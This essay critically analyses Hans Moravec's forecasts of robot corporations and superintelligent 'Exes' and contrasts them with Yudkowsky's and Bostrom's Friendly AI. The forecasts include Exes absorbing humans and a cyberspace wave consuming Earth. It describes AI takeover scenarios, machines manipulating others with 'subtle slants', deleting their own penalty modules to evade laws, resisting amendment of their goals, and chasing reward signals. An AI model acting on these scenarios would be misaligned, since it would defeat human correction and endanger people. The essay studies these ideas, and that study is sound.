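Moravec asked Platt to suppose that "a company goes out of business," leaving its research division in space without supervision. He called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". A factory on Earth would close if its company failed, because creditors would sell its machines or a power company would cut it off. The division in space would keep running, because it makes its own power and parts and creditors can't reach it.

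Moravec's controls on Earth could make such failures common, because he relied on the threat of bankruptcy or dissolution to keep companies useful and honest. Carrying out that threat against a company with a self-sufficient division in space could create another Ex, so a court that dissolved a dangerous company might release its most capable part.

A further built-in law could prevent this by requiring an orphaned division to accept a new owner or shut itself down. A company that met Moravec's ideal of being "happy to die to ensure their legality" should comply. His 1993 plan did not include such a law. He seems to have regarded the orphans as a natural development rather than a fault to correct, which fits the essay's abstract, where he calls the machines a possible "worthy successor" to humanity.

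The orphaned division would at first contain the same laws. But Moravec expected it to encounter few situations that invoked them, since it would be far from people and taxes. For example, a penalty for overcharging customers has no effect when there are no customers. He also expected the laws to lose importance as the division altered itself without human voters to direct the changes. Fish that live in dark caves have lost their eyes over many generations because damage to an eye does not disadvantage a fish where there is no light. An Ex-company could similarly damage an unused law while redesigning the system around it, and nothing would go wrong to reveal the mistake.

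The comparison assumes that the division does not care about the laws it never uses. Moravec intended his companies to want to comply with their laws, so a division might instead protect those laws when it alters itself. Designers of Friendly AI later made this kind of protection their central problem.

### Trade, mergers and predators

Moravec admitted that he struggled to imagine the society of the Exes and could offer only crude hints. Ex-humans and Ex-companies would exchange design tips until their origins hardly showed. Some would defend territory near a planet, close to the sun or out among the comets. Others would head for the nearest stars, and some would die, by miscalculation or by choice. They would barter inventions, discoveries, skills and entire personalities over a communication network. Moravec wrote in the essay that the diversity of this world would be "astronomically greater"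 than that of Earth's biosphere. The Futurist quotes nearly the same sentence from the 1999 book, so he kept at least this part of his forecast.

He compared the scene to pond water under a microscope, except that the creatures in it could be the size of planets. Large Exes would absorb small ones, and would sometimes divide or found colonies. Parasites would develop in hardware and software, and many would have begun as parts of larger beings.

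In his talk at *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, Moravec said that something similar had happened on Earth. The first organisms that copied themselves grew on the raw materials around them. Some of their descendants then began to eat other organisms like themselves, which were one of the best sources of raw material. He said that this also happens in some computer simulations of evolution. He meant to reassure the audience about engineered diseases, because immune systems had evolved in response.

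Moravec expected little open war among the Exes. He told Platt that "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces." Suppose three Exes each have a strength of 10. If two of them fight and each loses half its strength, the third can take them both. The first two therefore do better to negotiate, and Moravec expected Exes to settle most conflicts by compromise, joint venture, merger or a surrender that benefited both sides. But an Ex of strength 10 that attacks one of strength 1 might lose only a tenth of a point, which gives a third Ex no opening. The argument therefore applies only to fights between near equals.

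Exes could also take territory from their neighbours without a battle. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, Moravec described a land rush on the frontier and, behind it, a crowded region where every Ex is surrounded by others. An Ex there might expand by making threats or convincing promises about the benefits of a merger. One that understood minds better than its neighbours did might give them useful information with "subtle slants" that turned them to its purposes. Moravec wrote that the more powerful minds would "almost always" have the advantage.

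This competition makes the date of departure important. Moravec expected the frontier to develop faster than Earth's economy, and wrote that an Ex that failed to keep up would probably be "eaten", meaning that another would use its space, materials, energy and useful thoughts for its own goals. He thought this might routinely happen to people who "dally too long" before leaving. A few might escape beyond the solar system. Others might negotiate the terms of their absorption with an established Ex before they left, which he compared to students meeting company recruiters, or Faust taking bids for his soul.

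The severance payment therefore loses value over time. If Exes double in size every year, someone who leaves ten years after the first emigrants with the same payment will have neighbours about a thousand times as large. Voters could raise the payment, but Earth's slower economy could not keep up for long. Anyone who thought they might want to leave would have to go early, perhaps before they were sure, and the terms include no right to come back. Absolute freedom would mean little to a late emigrant, who would have no police protection from the many predators there.

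### Why Moravec expected Exes to stay decent

Moravec thought Ex-humans would probably remain decent despite this competition. "Why choose to become a psychopath?" he asked. He also thought Ex-companies would probably retain much of corporate law. He argued that even a superintelligence would foresee the future only dimly, especially where it involved beings more complex than itself, and that prototypes would reveal only short-term problems, so Exes would keep habits that had worked for a long time.

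Moravec also thought Exes would benefit from behaving decently. "In the land of immortals", he wrote, "reputation is a ponderous force." A person can keep up relationships with about two hundred others, but an Ex would have a memory like a credit bureau's, with room for billions. Everyone would know who had cheated, and trustworthy Exes would find partners for trade and joint ventures far more easily.

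In an invented example, an honest deal is worth 1 to an Ex and cheating is worth 10, but nobody deals with a cheat again. If there is a 5 per cent chance after each deal that it was the Ex's last, the Ex can expect twenty deals. Honesty is then worth 20, twice as much as cheating. The shared memory is essential because a cheat remembered only by its victims could collect 10 from one stranger after another.

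The argument also requires Exes to live long, which conflicts with the rest of Moravec's forecast. His Exes do not die of old age, but their neighbours may eat them. If the chance that a deal is the last rises to 20 per cent, an Ex can expect only five deals, and it does better by cheating. Reputation would thus work best among large, secure Exes, because one about to lose its territory would have little reason to keep its promises.

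The "subtle slants" are another difficulty, because a reputation depends on victims noticing that somebody has harmed them and telling others. If an Ex successfully altered a neighbour's purposes, the neighbour might recommend that Ex highly.

Partners also need to know whom they are dealing with. Exes constantly redesign themselves, merge and divide, so an Ex that kept its promises last year might have a different mind this year. Moravec suggested that an Ex might divide its mental makeup into a detailed design, which it would change often, and a "constitution" of general principles, which it would rarely change. He compared the constitution to a person's fundamental beliefs, as opposed to general knowledge. He proposed this as a way for Exes to preserve their own integrity, but if other Exes could inspect the constitution, they could also trust a partner whose design had changed many times.

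Engineers already keep general principles through radical changes of material. Radios kept the superheterodyne circuit design when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and bridges kept the arch when iron replaced stone. An Ex would similarly choose not to question its constitution while it rebuilt everything else. It might occasionally alter a clause, by accident or after long study, or adopt part of another Ex's constitution. Exes with effective constitutions would slowly become more numerous, and those with very bad ones would die out. Moravec called the constitutions "both the DNA and the moral code of the postbiological world".

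This arrangement resembles his design for robot corporations, in which simple conditioning modules govern much cleverer planning modules. On Earth, however, voters would choose a company's laws and correct them when the results were bad, while in space selection would keep whatever helped an Ex to survive and spread. Selection could favor a principle such as "keep your contracts" because it attracts partners, but "protect the helpless" would need some other advantage.

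### Neighbours with nothing to trade

The table uses invented numbers to compare what a large Ex would gain by eating three different neighbours, before any damage to its reputation.

| Neighbour | Material gained | Cost of the fight | Future trade lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An equally large Ex | 100 | 90 | 50 | −40 |
| A small Ex with useful inventions | 5 | 1 | 20 | −16 |
| A late emigrant with nothing to sell | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

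The first two are safe even if nobody else is watching. The late emigrant is safe only if other Exes would punish the attacker by withholding trade worth more than 4. Whether they would depends on what they want to know about a trading partner. Moravec's comparison with credit bureaus doesn't show that the emigrant would be safe, because a credit bureau records whether people repay their lenders, not how they treat strangers. People likewise sign contracts with meat companies, which slaughter animals, without worrying that they will be slaughtered themselves.

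Moravec's forecast supports this reading. In the same essay, he predicted that Exes would be decent and that they would routinely absorb people who left late. These predictions are hard to reconcile unless decency means honesty towards partners and doesn't require sparing the weak.

A weak emigrant could gain some protection by getting an Ex to agree publicly to absorb them on certain terms, perhaps keeping their memories and personality intact. Breaking the agreement would be the kind of cheating that other Exes care about. The terms would be better if several Exes were bidding, but the emigrant would need something worth bidding for, such as unusual skills or the severance payment, and would have to negotiate before becoming easy prey.

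Predators might also learn restraint. In his 2000 talk, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, Moravec said that diseases can be extremely deadly in the short run but tend to become milder in the long run, because killing the host doesn't benefit them. This might apply to parasites among the Exes, which need a living host, but an Ex that wants its neighbour's matter doesn't need the neighbour alive.

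Kindness could also survive because it slows growth only slightly. Suppose two groups of Exes start out equal, and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the other grows by 9 per cent because it leaves weak neighbours alone. After 250 years the ruthless group is about ten times as large. If sparing the weak slowed growth by only a thousandth as much, that tenfold gap would take about 250,000 years to develop, and a decent constitution could last a very long time. Ex-humans might well keep one, since they would start with human feelings and not just a list of corporate laws.

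But a single predatory neighbour is enough to end the arrangement for a weak emigrant. If each of thirty neighbours is 95 per cent likely to be decent, the chance that all of them are is only about one in five. Stronger neighbours also give up more by showing restraint when the weak own more. They would lose little by leaving a homestead on one asteroid alone, but Earth, where most people would still be living on their pensions, has about 2,500 times the mass of the entire asteroid belt.

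## What would become of Earth and its people in the end?

Moravec expected the Exes to make use of all that mass. *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, his fullest account of this ending, begins the story on the frontier, where Exes turn raw matter into machines that convert more matter. Exes behind the frontier are surrounded by neighbours, so they can grow only by rebuilding the matter they already hold. They make it into computing elements, then shrink the elements so that more fit and each runs faster. Eventually every small movement of matter is part of a calculation.

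Moravec called the result cyberspace. Its inhabitants would live as software, without a body in any particular place, and could send an idea or a whole personality to a neighbour at the speed of light. He did not claim to know how this would work, since physics had not yet found the exact rules for matter and space. He guessed that Exes might arrange matter into forms that are to ordinary particles what a knitted sweater is to a tangled ball of yarn.

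Cyberspace would eventually become so much more capable than physical machinery that it would win on the frontier too. The conversion of matter into cyberspace would then overtake the machines and spread as "a bubble of Mind expanding at near lightspeed", with Earth at its centre. Moravec had wanted law-abiding robot companies to protect Earth from attackers in space, but here he called them conservative, somewhat backward and "helpless against a wave that subverts their very substance". Under their police clauses, they would withhold services or use force, but neither would stop an opponent that was already rearranging their atoms. They would also have no time to prepare, because the wave would arrive right behind any warning. At the speed of light, it would cross the planet in about four hundredths of a second.

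People who had left early would be no safer. Moravec expected the wave to absorb the first Exes in their starships, along with the Voyager probes and any alien life it met.

The speed is the least supported part of this forecast. Software can travel at the speed of light inside cyberspace because a computer at the other end receives it. At the edge there is only ordinary matter that has to be physically rebuilt, and Moravec did not say what could rebuild it that fast. A slower wave would give Earth some warning, although its defenders would still face far more powerful minds.

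Moravec described a less abrupt version to Platt. Machines in space would use up the material around them and form a warmly glowing sphere of cyberspace, with hardly anything visible on a human scale. As the sphere grew towards Earth, the sphere's inhabitants would eventually be tempted to use the planet. Moravec did not think humanity would "last long under these conditions", but he believed the takeover would be "swift and painless".

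Moravec expected humanity's protected retirement to be temporary. He didn't say when it would end, but his essay places the comfortable pensioners "around 2050" and the expansion of the Exes in "2100 and beyond", so someone born in 2050 might live to see the end of that retirement.

Moravec thought the people themselves might live on in simulation. Cyberspace could record everything it consumed, he suggested, and the recorded beings might "continue to live and grow as if nothing had happened". The robots would perhaps go on defending a simulated Earth full of simulated humans.

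### How much room would people need?

To support this, Moravec estimated that a human brain could be encoded in less than 10^15 bits, and he allowed a thousand times as much for a person's body and surroundings. The table gives his figures.

| What the storage holds | Bits |
|---|---|
| One human mind | 10^15 |
| One person with a body and surroundings | 10^18 |
| A city of a million people | 10^24 |
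| The world's population with its surroundings | 10^28 |
| The most that the matter of one human body could hold | 10^45 |
| The most that the matter of Earth could hold | 10^75 |

The last two figures come from the Bekenstein bound, a physical limit on the information a sphere can hold. The limit is proportional to the sphere's mass times its radius, and is about 2.6 × 10^43 bits for one kilogram and a radius of one metre. For a 70-kilogram person in a sphere of the same radius, the limit is about 1.8 × 10^45 bits, which Moravec rounded to 10^45.

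The matter of a single body could in principle hold the world's population 10^17 times over (10^45 divided by 10^28). Moravec also wrote that it could hold a quadrillion individuals, each with a quadrillion times the capacity of a human mind.

Nobody knows how to build anything close to the bound. Moravec suggested turning an atom's mass into many weak photons, each storing one bit. Weaker photons would allow more bits, but they have longer wavelengths, so they take up more space, take longer to read and tolerate less heat.

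His argument hardly depends on the bound, though. A human body contains about 7 × 10^27 atoms, so at one bit per atom it could store everyone alive in 1995. Even if the estimate for a mind were a million times too low, everyone would still fit into about 100,000 tonnes of matter, roughly the weight of a large aircraft carrier. The figures show that preserving humanity would take a negligible part of the resources available.

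They do not show that anybody would bother. Moravec told Platt that the machines would be interested in us as their past, much as people are curious about how life on Earth began. But scientists can study the origins of life from fossils and a few living samples, without keeping every microbe alive. In his own essay, Moravec expected the superminds to think of humans about as often as humans think of bacteria. He argued that they would be so large and last so long that even very rare moments of interest would add up to an enormous number of replays.

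A stored person also experiences nothing until somebody runs the program, and in Moravec's cyberspace computing costs money. Only successful enterprises could afford storage and processing, and those that failed to cover their costs would shrink and disappear. Simulated people would thus be pensioners again, but they would have no votes or taxes to secure support from the minds that ran them, which would owe them nothing.

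Moravec thought most human minds running as software would fail to earn their own living. A human mind needs the sense of having a body, and he pointed out that people begin to hallucinate after twelve hours in a sensory-deprivation tank. Such a mind would therefore have to carry a simulated body everywhere and see other programs as animals or demons, and accounts as piles of gold. He compared it to a deep-sea diver plodding through a troupe of acrobatic dolphins. A few people might make a living from human-flavoured art. The rest could buy faster mental parts from the AIs until no trace of the original body remained in their thinking. Moravec wrote that by then such a mind would be "hardly human: it will have become an AI".

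### The robot surgeon

The storage figures matter to the people concerned only if a simulated person really is the person. Moravec argues in *Mind Children* that this is so. He defines the essence of a person as the pattern and process in the head and body, as opposed to the machinery that supports them. If the process continues, he argues, so does the person, and the rest is only jelly. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum translated this key passage into German in his 1990 lecture *Künstliche Intelligenz als Endlösung der Menschenfrage*.

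Moravec had held a similar view since high school, when another student told him that no machine could ever be truly human. According to Platt, Moravec suggested replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, and asked at what point the humanness would disappear.

Moravec explores this question through a story about a robot surgeon who copies a conscious patient's brain into a computer layer by layer. The mathematician Roger Penrose (1990) quoted the operation at length in *Matter Over Mind*, his review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books. In the book, while the patient holds down a button, electrodes override the nerve cells around a copied layer, and the simulation does that layer's work. When the patient lets go, the tissue takes over again. The surgeon removes the tissue only after the patient has compared the two and is satisfied.

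*The Universal Robot* describes what happens to the patient after the operation. The new mind has a speed control, which the patient turns up from 1 to 10,000, so that a friend's sentence takes hours to hear. The patient gets bored, has the machines weaken the capacity for boredom, and then needs more memory for the longer thoughts that follow. Moravec comments "That's life" when friends complain that the patient has become more like a machine.

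The story proves that the patient survived only if three separate assumptions are true: a computer can do everything that brain tissue does, running the program produces experience as well as the right behaviour, and the resulting mind is the patient rather than a new one with the patient's memories. The button tests only whether the program sends the right signals.

Penrose himself rejected the assumption about computers because he believed that conscious thought relies on physical processes that no computer can imitate. He also described the view of the philosopher John Searle, who accepted that a computer might simulate a brain perfectly but denied that the simulation would feel or understand anything. If Searle was right and people followed Moravec's advice, Penrose wrote, consciousness on this planet would have surrendered to "insentient robots". He found it a great pity that Moravec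 did not even tell readers that the matter was controversial.

Penrose also doubted that patients would notice if something went wrong. The brain's cortex works in subtle ways, and a person might not miss a small part of it. As the operation went on, less and less of the conscious self would remain to detect a difference, so awareness could fade unnoticed. Moravec could answer that a good enough simulation keeps the patient's judgement intact. But a simulation that sent all the right signals would make the patient report "no difference" whether or not any experience remained, so the report is no evidence against Searle.

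Copies are a problem for the assumption about identity, because a program that can run on one computer can run on two. After an hour the two minds would have different memories, and one could die while the other lived, so they cannot both be the same person as the patient. Moravec was happy with copies and even suggested that an emigrant might leave one on Earth. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters is whether someone suitably continuous with me carries on, even if that someone is not strictly me. This would rescue much of Moravec's view, but people who hope to survive usually hope that they themselves will carry on.

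### Patterns in a rock

The argument resumed when the philosopher Colin McGinn reviewed Moravec's second book for the New York Times in *Hello, HAL* (1999). He enjoyed its forecasts as "good knockabout stuff", but thought Moravec wrote bizarre and incomprehensible things about consciousness, treating it as an abstraction like number and a mere interpretation of what the brain does. Tech Monitor reported that McGinn also criticised all three books he reviewed for relying too much on the Turing test, which judges a machine's intelligence by its conversation.

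Four days later, Moravec (1999) replied to the editor in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*. McGinn had endorsed Searle's best-known argument, in which a person who knows no Chinese converses in it by following written rules, without understanding a word. Moravec answered that one second of intelligent conversation would take this person perhaps 50,000 years and billions of scratch notes. He argued that the understanding would be in the changing pattern of symbols on the notes, and that it did not matter that the person shuffling them lacked it. He wrote that computer scientists work with such patterns every day, since the same pattern in memory can be a number, text or a snippet of sound.

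He then raised a better objection himself, from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. If a mind exists wherever somebody can interpret a physical pattern as one, then the moving particles of an ordinary rock should also contain minds under some interpretation. Putnam thought this absurd and gave up the line of reasoning, but Moravec accepted it and explored the consequences in the last chapter of *Robot*, the one McGinn could not follow.

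This view undermines the comfort that simulation was supposed to offer. If every rock already contains, under some interpretation, every person who might ever live, then the superminds preserve nobody by simulating them. People would be equally safe if the wave ground them to dust. To value the simulations, Moravec needs a reason why a pattern that a computer actually runs matters more than one that a reader could find in gravel. His letter doesn't give one, though many philosophers would, for instance that the states of a real program cause one another in the right way.

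### People who never agreed

The surgeon's patient volunteers for the operation and approves every stage of it, but the wave would reach people on Earth without their consent. Most of them would have decided against the escape clause because they preferred to stay human. Moravec told Platt that he was only suggesting "that we give people a choice", and that the free market would offer progress without forcing it on anyone. This is true of a cleaning robot, which people can refuse to buy, but not of the wave.

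If the pattern view is right, being caught in the wave is roughly like being moved in your sleep by a kidnapper to an identical house that he owns. You come to no immediate harm, but he controls everything in the house. If the pattern view is wrong, the wave kills everyone and replaces them with replicas. The replicas would remember an ordinary morning and notice nothing wrong, so even the superminds might never find out whether people had survived or been replaced.

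Moravec also expected the owners to make changes. He wrote that past lives would recur in faithful renditions, artistic variations and complete fictions. He told Platt, with amusement, that the machines could save space by removing "the redundant stuff that isn't important". A person might disagree with a supermind about which memories are redundant. The pattern view has no obvious rule for how much an editor can change before the original person is gone.

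The faithful renditions are worse in that they would repeat human suffering. Moravec imagined whole world histories returning again and again "with all their living, feeling inhabitants", and those histories contain plagues, famines and torture. If a replay were accurate enough for a victim to survive in it, it would also be accurate enough to hurt them. The superminds would be inflicting all of this again to satisfy an occasional, brief interest. Moravec did not discuss this problem, but he cannot consistently treat the replays as real when he promises survival and as stories when somebody suffers in them.

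The wave could scan only people who were alive when it came, but Moravec expected the superminds to work out earlier lives from surviving clues. In *Mind Children* he had thought it "might be fun" to resurrect all the past inhabitants of Earth by running the equations of physics backwards from the present. Penrose called this "a total misconception", since no increase in computing power would make it possible and nobody could know the present state of the world accurately enough. Some of the evidence is also permanently out of reach, because light that left Earth in 1800 carried information away, and a wave that travels slower than light can never catch up with it.

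Moravec concluded from the number of replays that our world is probably one of them. The original happens once at most, so if there were a million replays, the odds against this being the original would be a million to one. He told Platt that the chance of things being as they seem was "essentially negligible". But he called his projection of the future "at least 50 percent probable". If it is wrong, there may be no replays, so by his figures the chance that this is the original could be close to a half.

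### Why Moravec thought it was good

Platt suggested that the machines would eventually bring about our demise. "But I don't consider it a demise," Moravec replied. He again compared the robots to children, and added that they were much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children were.

Moravec's idea that the machines would be our children offers a different consolation from his idea that they could resurrect us. A parent who leaves healthy children may die content but still dies, whereas a person whom the machines resurrect has survived, whether or not the machines are anything like children. Moravec combined both ideas with his prediction that machines would displace us in any case, and the three claims need separate support. Competition between machines might make the replacement of humanity very likely without making it good. The replacement might be good because of what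 the machines go on to do, even if they preserve nobody. They might also preserve everybody in a world so cruel that it would have been better to preserve nobody.

Moravec had several reasons for calling the replacement good. He thought ordinary death was already a disaster for the mind, complaining in *Mind Children* that "Too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us", whereas our genes usually live on in relatives. Compared with that loss, a scan by a supermind looks like a rescue. He also thought the future would be more interesting without us, and asked Platt whether we really wanted "More millennia of the same old human soap opera" when people had surely already played out most of the interesting scenarios.

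The first reason is strong for somebody who is about to die anyway and believes in pattern identity, but weak for healthy people who expect centuries of robot medicine. Boredom with the soap opera is a matter of taste, and those who had stayed on Earth would presumably be the ones who still liked it.

The comparison with children depends on how much the machines would still have in common with us. Moravec's early robots would learn their skills and goals from people. But after long competition and redesign, his superminds would be busy with affairs that are to human concerns "as ours are to those of bacteria". We are descended from microbes too, and we use the planet without considering their interests. The machines could also take over Earth while people were still alive and use them as building material, which children don't do to their parents.

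### The moral critics

Most reviewers were kinder to Moravec than these objections might suggest. Analog (1999) quoted his recollection in *Robot* that *Mind Children* received "many nice reviews" and "an angry few" that used words like "horrific", "nightmare" and "immoral". Brad Leithauser's New Yorker review, *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989), noted that Moravec was in effect asking readers to redraw the tree of life so that plants and animals would no longer be its main division. Penrose, one of the angrier critics, twice called the surgeon passage horrific and was alarmed by how calmly Moravec viewed a future beyond all human control. But his main complaint was that readers could not tell the book's established science from its wild speculation.

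Weizenbaum thought such complaints missed the point. He taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had written ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist. On 1 February 1990, in Klagenfurt, Austria, he gave a lecture whose title means "Artificial intelligence as the final solution to the human question". He said he had read about 25 reviews of *Mind Children*, and that every one had asked whether the plan was feasible. He doubted that it was, but he feared the idea rather than the robots. He quoted the book's prediction that people would quietly disappear like aged parents and that very little would be lost. Someone who believed this, he argued, might find a nuclear war less terrible, since humanity was going to vanish anyway.

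He said the attitude was common among his colleagues. About twenty years earlier, participants at a seminar with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had discussed where people's loyalty should lie if humanity ever came into conflict with intelligence in the universe. Weizenbaum was the only one who chose humanity.

The Nazi comparison was deliberate, and Platt reported that Weizenbaum considered *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. In *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, an interview first published in German in 2000, Bernhard Pörksen asked him to justify the comparison. Weizenbaum, whose Jewish family had fled Germany in 1936, said that Moravec obviously did not practise the Hitler salute in front of the mirror, but that he and Hitler shared a contempt for actual human beings and the fantasy of a perfect new one. He thought describing people as vermin had helped make mass murder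 possible, and that describing them as replaceable machines could make their end seem bearable too.

The comparison with the Nazis is unfair to Moravec in an important way, because they set out to kill people, while he wanted to give everybody a pension and let anyone who wished remain human. Weizenbaum was also wrong to say that Moravec despised the body, at least by 1995, when Moravec wrote that transplanted minds would go mad without the sense of having one. But Weizenbaum's argument was about what people might come to tolerate, and *Bodies, Robots, Minds* supports him there, since its ending takes only a few cheerful sentences to do away with everyone who chose to stay on Earth.

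Weizenbaum objected to telling living people that their disappearance would be a small loss. Moravec's standard reply, that the machines are our descendants, addresses who would inherit the universe but does not answer this objection. When Platt asked about the rights of people who did not love progress, Moravec said, a little impatiently, "they'll get used to it!"

Laura Spinney's secondhand report in 2026 of a Silicon Valley dinner suggests that Weizenbaum had some reason to worry about the idea spreading.

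## How did Friendly AI differ from Moravec's plan?

Weizenbaum thought the very idea of replacing humanity was dangerous. Around 2000, some people who were as sure as Moravec that superhuman machines were coming began to ask how to build machines that would keep caring about humanity. The most prominent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher born in 1979 who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

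Yudkowsky's own view as a teenager had been closer to Moravec's. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he recalled thinking at sixteen that he only had to create a powerful self-improving process and "wave it cheerily on its way". He blamed this on a philosophical blunder about how morality worked, and wrote that he was twenty before he admitted there was a problem.

Yudkowsky's first long answer, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), began as a small companion to a paper on building AI. When he announced the first version to a mailing list in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), it was more than twice as long as the rest of that paper. He used the term "Friendly AI" for machines that make plans in the real world and act in ways that benefit people, even after improving themselves far beyond the human level. He ruled out any method that relied on the AI having limited intelligence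 or false beliefs, because it would fail in the long run. As a precaution, he also assumed that nobody could constrain the AI by force.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom soon took up the idea, arguing in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence should have friendliness as its top goal. He cited Moravec's *Robot* only as one of several sources for the view that superintelligence might arrive within a few decades. Yudkowsky does not seem to have regarded Moravec as a predecessor. In a draft of a later chapter on the dangers of AI, he wrote that he knew of no major works on the subject to cite (Yudkowsky 2006).

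### The case against a list of laws

Yudkowsky agreed with Moravec that a robot need not rebel, and gave a fuller evolutionary explanation. Human ancestors lived in tribes where politics helped determine who got food and mates, so they evolved to resent exploitation and to replace the chief when they could. An AI without this history might still do terrible things, but not out of resentment. Bostrom also found it plausible that a superintelligence could serve humanity and have no wish to liberate itself.

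Moravec added police and anti-trust clauses to his built-in laws as safeguards, but Yudkowsky thought people who kept adding safeguards had an "adversarial attitude" and treated an AI like a human they suspected of planning to betray them. Many of their precautions would matter only long after the AI had started to go wrong, and by then, he wrote, "you've already lost". *What is Friendly AI?*, a short introduction from the same year, compares this to charging at a locked door and finding it ajar.

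Yudkowsky accepted some safeguards, because a stray particle of radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory and a programmer can make a mistake. A Friendly AI should want protection against such accidents as much as its makers do, so they could ask it to help build the safeguards. Moravec's police clauses rely on other companies, whereas Yudkowsky wanted the machine to help keep itself from becoming an outlaw.

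He also had a theory of why instructions go wrong. He described a wish as a region in a space of possible interpretations. Interpretations near the centre fulfil the spirit of the wish as well as the letter, while those at the edges fulfil only the letter. A resentful genie deliberately chooses an interpretation at the edge because it has wishes of its own. A golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, ends up there because it doesn't understand what its master wants.

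The robot corporation that found a tax loophole resembles the genie, though without the resentment. It may understand the law perfectly well, but its desire for profit drives it to the limit of what the law allows. Moravec would add a clause to the law, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to remove the motive for exploiting loopholes. He pointed out that people who decide to cross a street don't worry that they might interpret this as a decision to pave it over, because the wish is their own. He wanted a Friendly AI to hold human wishes as its own too, which he called "unity of will".

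This would be hard to achieve in Moravec's economy. His companies serve people partly because they must compete for customers' money, and that competition gives them a motive to exploit loopholes. A company that fully shared its customers' wishes would not need the competition, and might lose to one that cared more about profit.

In 2004 Yudkowsky added an argument about what any list of laws leaves out. Suppose we could write everything a person cares about as a sum:

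U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

Here x is a state of the world, and each term measures how well that state satisfies one human drive. Programmers who wrote ten commandments might give an AI rough copies of the first ten terms. The AI would then choose whatever world scored highest on those ten and ignore the other 235. Yudkowsky mentioned *With Folded Hands*, a science fiction story in which robots protect people from harm and distress but disregard their liberty.

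Moravec's list of laws would be far longer than ten commandments, but legislators write for companies run by people, who already share most human drives. Legislators don't have to tell a toy company that children should enjoy themselves, because its employees already know this. A robot corporation would have to learn it from its customers' spending, and might learn only what makes children ask for more toys.

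### Goals that the machine can correct

Yudkowsky expected programmers to make mistakes about morality as well as about code. A really good Friendly AI, he wrote in 2001, would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. It would need to be able to choose between moralities, as people do when they grow up and revise what their parents taught them.

In his method, the AI treats its stated goals as hypotheses. He called this external reference semantics, meaning that the goals refer to something outside the AI's current description of them. The programmers' statements about the goals are evidence, and the AI can discover that some of them are misleading.

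He used an imaginary planet to illustrate how goals depend on facts. Two parties there, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on, but both want fewer accidents. If the Dexters programmed a traffic controller with the single rule "keep right", it would enforce the rule even if driving on the left were safer. A controller that had learned why the Dexters wanted the rule would look at the accident figures.

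An invented example shows how the AI might correct a goal. Its programmers have told it to prevent injuries. It is 90 per cent confident that they mean all injuries, and gives a 10 per cent chance that they mean only injuries people haven't chosen to risk. When it closes the football pitches, the programmers protest. If they had meant all injuries, there would have been only a 1 per cent chance of a protest. If they had meant the narrower goal, the chance would have been 90 per cent. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the narrower goal is now:

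(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91

The AI reopens the pitches. An AI whose fixed goal was to prevent all injuries would have treated the same protest as an obstacle.

Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to study the considerations that shaped the programmers' moral judgements, so that it could tell a principle from a prejudice. It would examine how it had acquired its own goals too. If it found that one came from a typing mistake, it would have a reason to discard that goal, because nobody had intended it.

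All of this works only if the AI's hypotheses include the right goal and it interprets the evidence sensibly, and it works less well as the AI becomes more certain. An AI that is 99.99 per cent sure of a slightly wrong goal will hardly revise that goal when people protest, because it is already almost certain of what they want. Yudkowsky himself later raised this problem about machines that are uncertain of their goals.

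In 2004 Yudkowsky complained that he had seen no other proposal for AI morality that allowed for its designers being wrong. Moravec's essays had allowed for this to some extent, since voters could revise and tune the laws, provided the companies let them.

### Why would a friendly machine stay friendly?

Bostrom argued that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal would not deliberately get rid of that goal. A true friend wants to go on caring about you, so he would not try to turn himself into someone who wants to hurt you. More generally, you choose whether to change your goals based on the goals you have at the time. If your top goal is X, and turning yourself into someone who wants Y would make X less likely, you have a reason not to do it.

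Bostrom limited the argument to minds with a clear top goal. People have competing drives and may have no such goal, so they sometimes change what they want most. He took this as a reason to build a superintelligence with an explicit goal.

Whether a robot corporation would protect its laws in this way depends on how its conditioning modules work. Suppose the company in the earlier tax example can also delete the module that imposes the 10-point penalty for evasion.

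| Option | Score by the modules it has now | Score by the modules it will have afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| File honestly | 5 | 5 |
| Evade the tax | −1 | −1 |
| Delete the penalty, then evade | −1 | 9 |

A company that judges the future by its present modules rejects the deletion because it would lead to tax evasion, while a company that only wants to avoid negative signals deletes the module because no signal will come. Moravec's descriptions fit both kinds of company. His robots avoid a collision because they imagine it and dislike it, but they also learn from signals, and a machine that learns from signals may come to care about the signals themselves. In Yudkowsky's extreme example, an AI that people reward by pressing a button fills the solar system with ever larger records of its total reward.

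However, the safer kind of company would resist changes to its built-in laws. Suppose it earns 8 from a loophole, and a new clause would reduce that to 5. If it judges the future by its present motives, it would prefer to stop lawmakers from changing its software. Moravec would need another built-in law against resisting amendments, with a penalty greater than the 3 it would lose. Yudkowsky noticed the same problem, writing that a self-modifying machine with constant goals "won't let anyone tamper" with them. He wanted the AI to treat its goals as hypotheses partly so that it would welcome corrections.

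The plans differ most clearly in how they treat a self-improving machine on a distant asteroid that nobody has inspected for a century. Moravec expected the machine's built-in laws to fade from disuse, and relied on a planetary defence to protect Earth. In Friendly AI, such fading would mean complete failure. The machine would have to check how each revision to itself would affect its goals, including goals it had not needed for a hundred years. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to rebuild its safeguards if someone deleted them.

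A machine that tries to preserve its goal can still lose it by accident. If it revises itself a million times, and each revision has a one-in-a-million chance of damaging the goal unnoticed, the goal has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all. Raising that chance to 99 per cent would require a risk of about one in a hundred million per revision, which ordinary software testing could hardly confirm.

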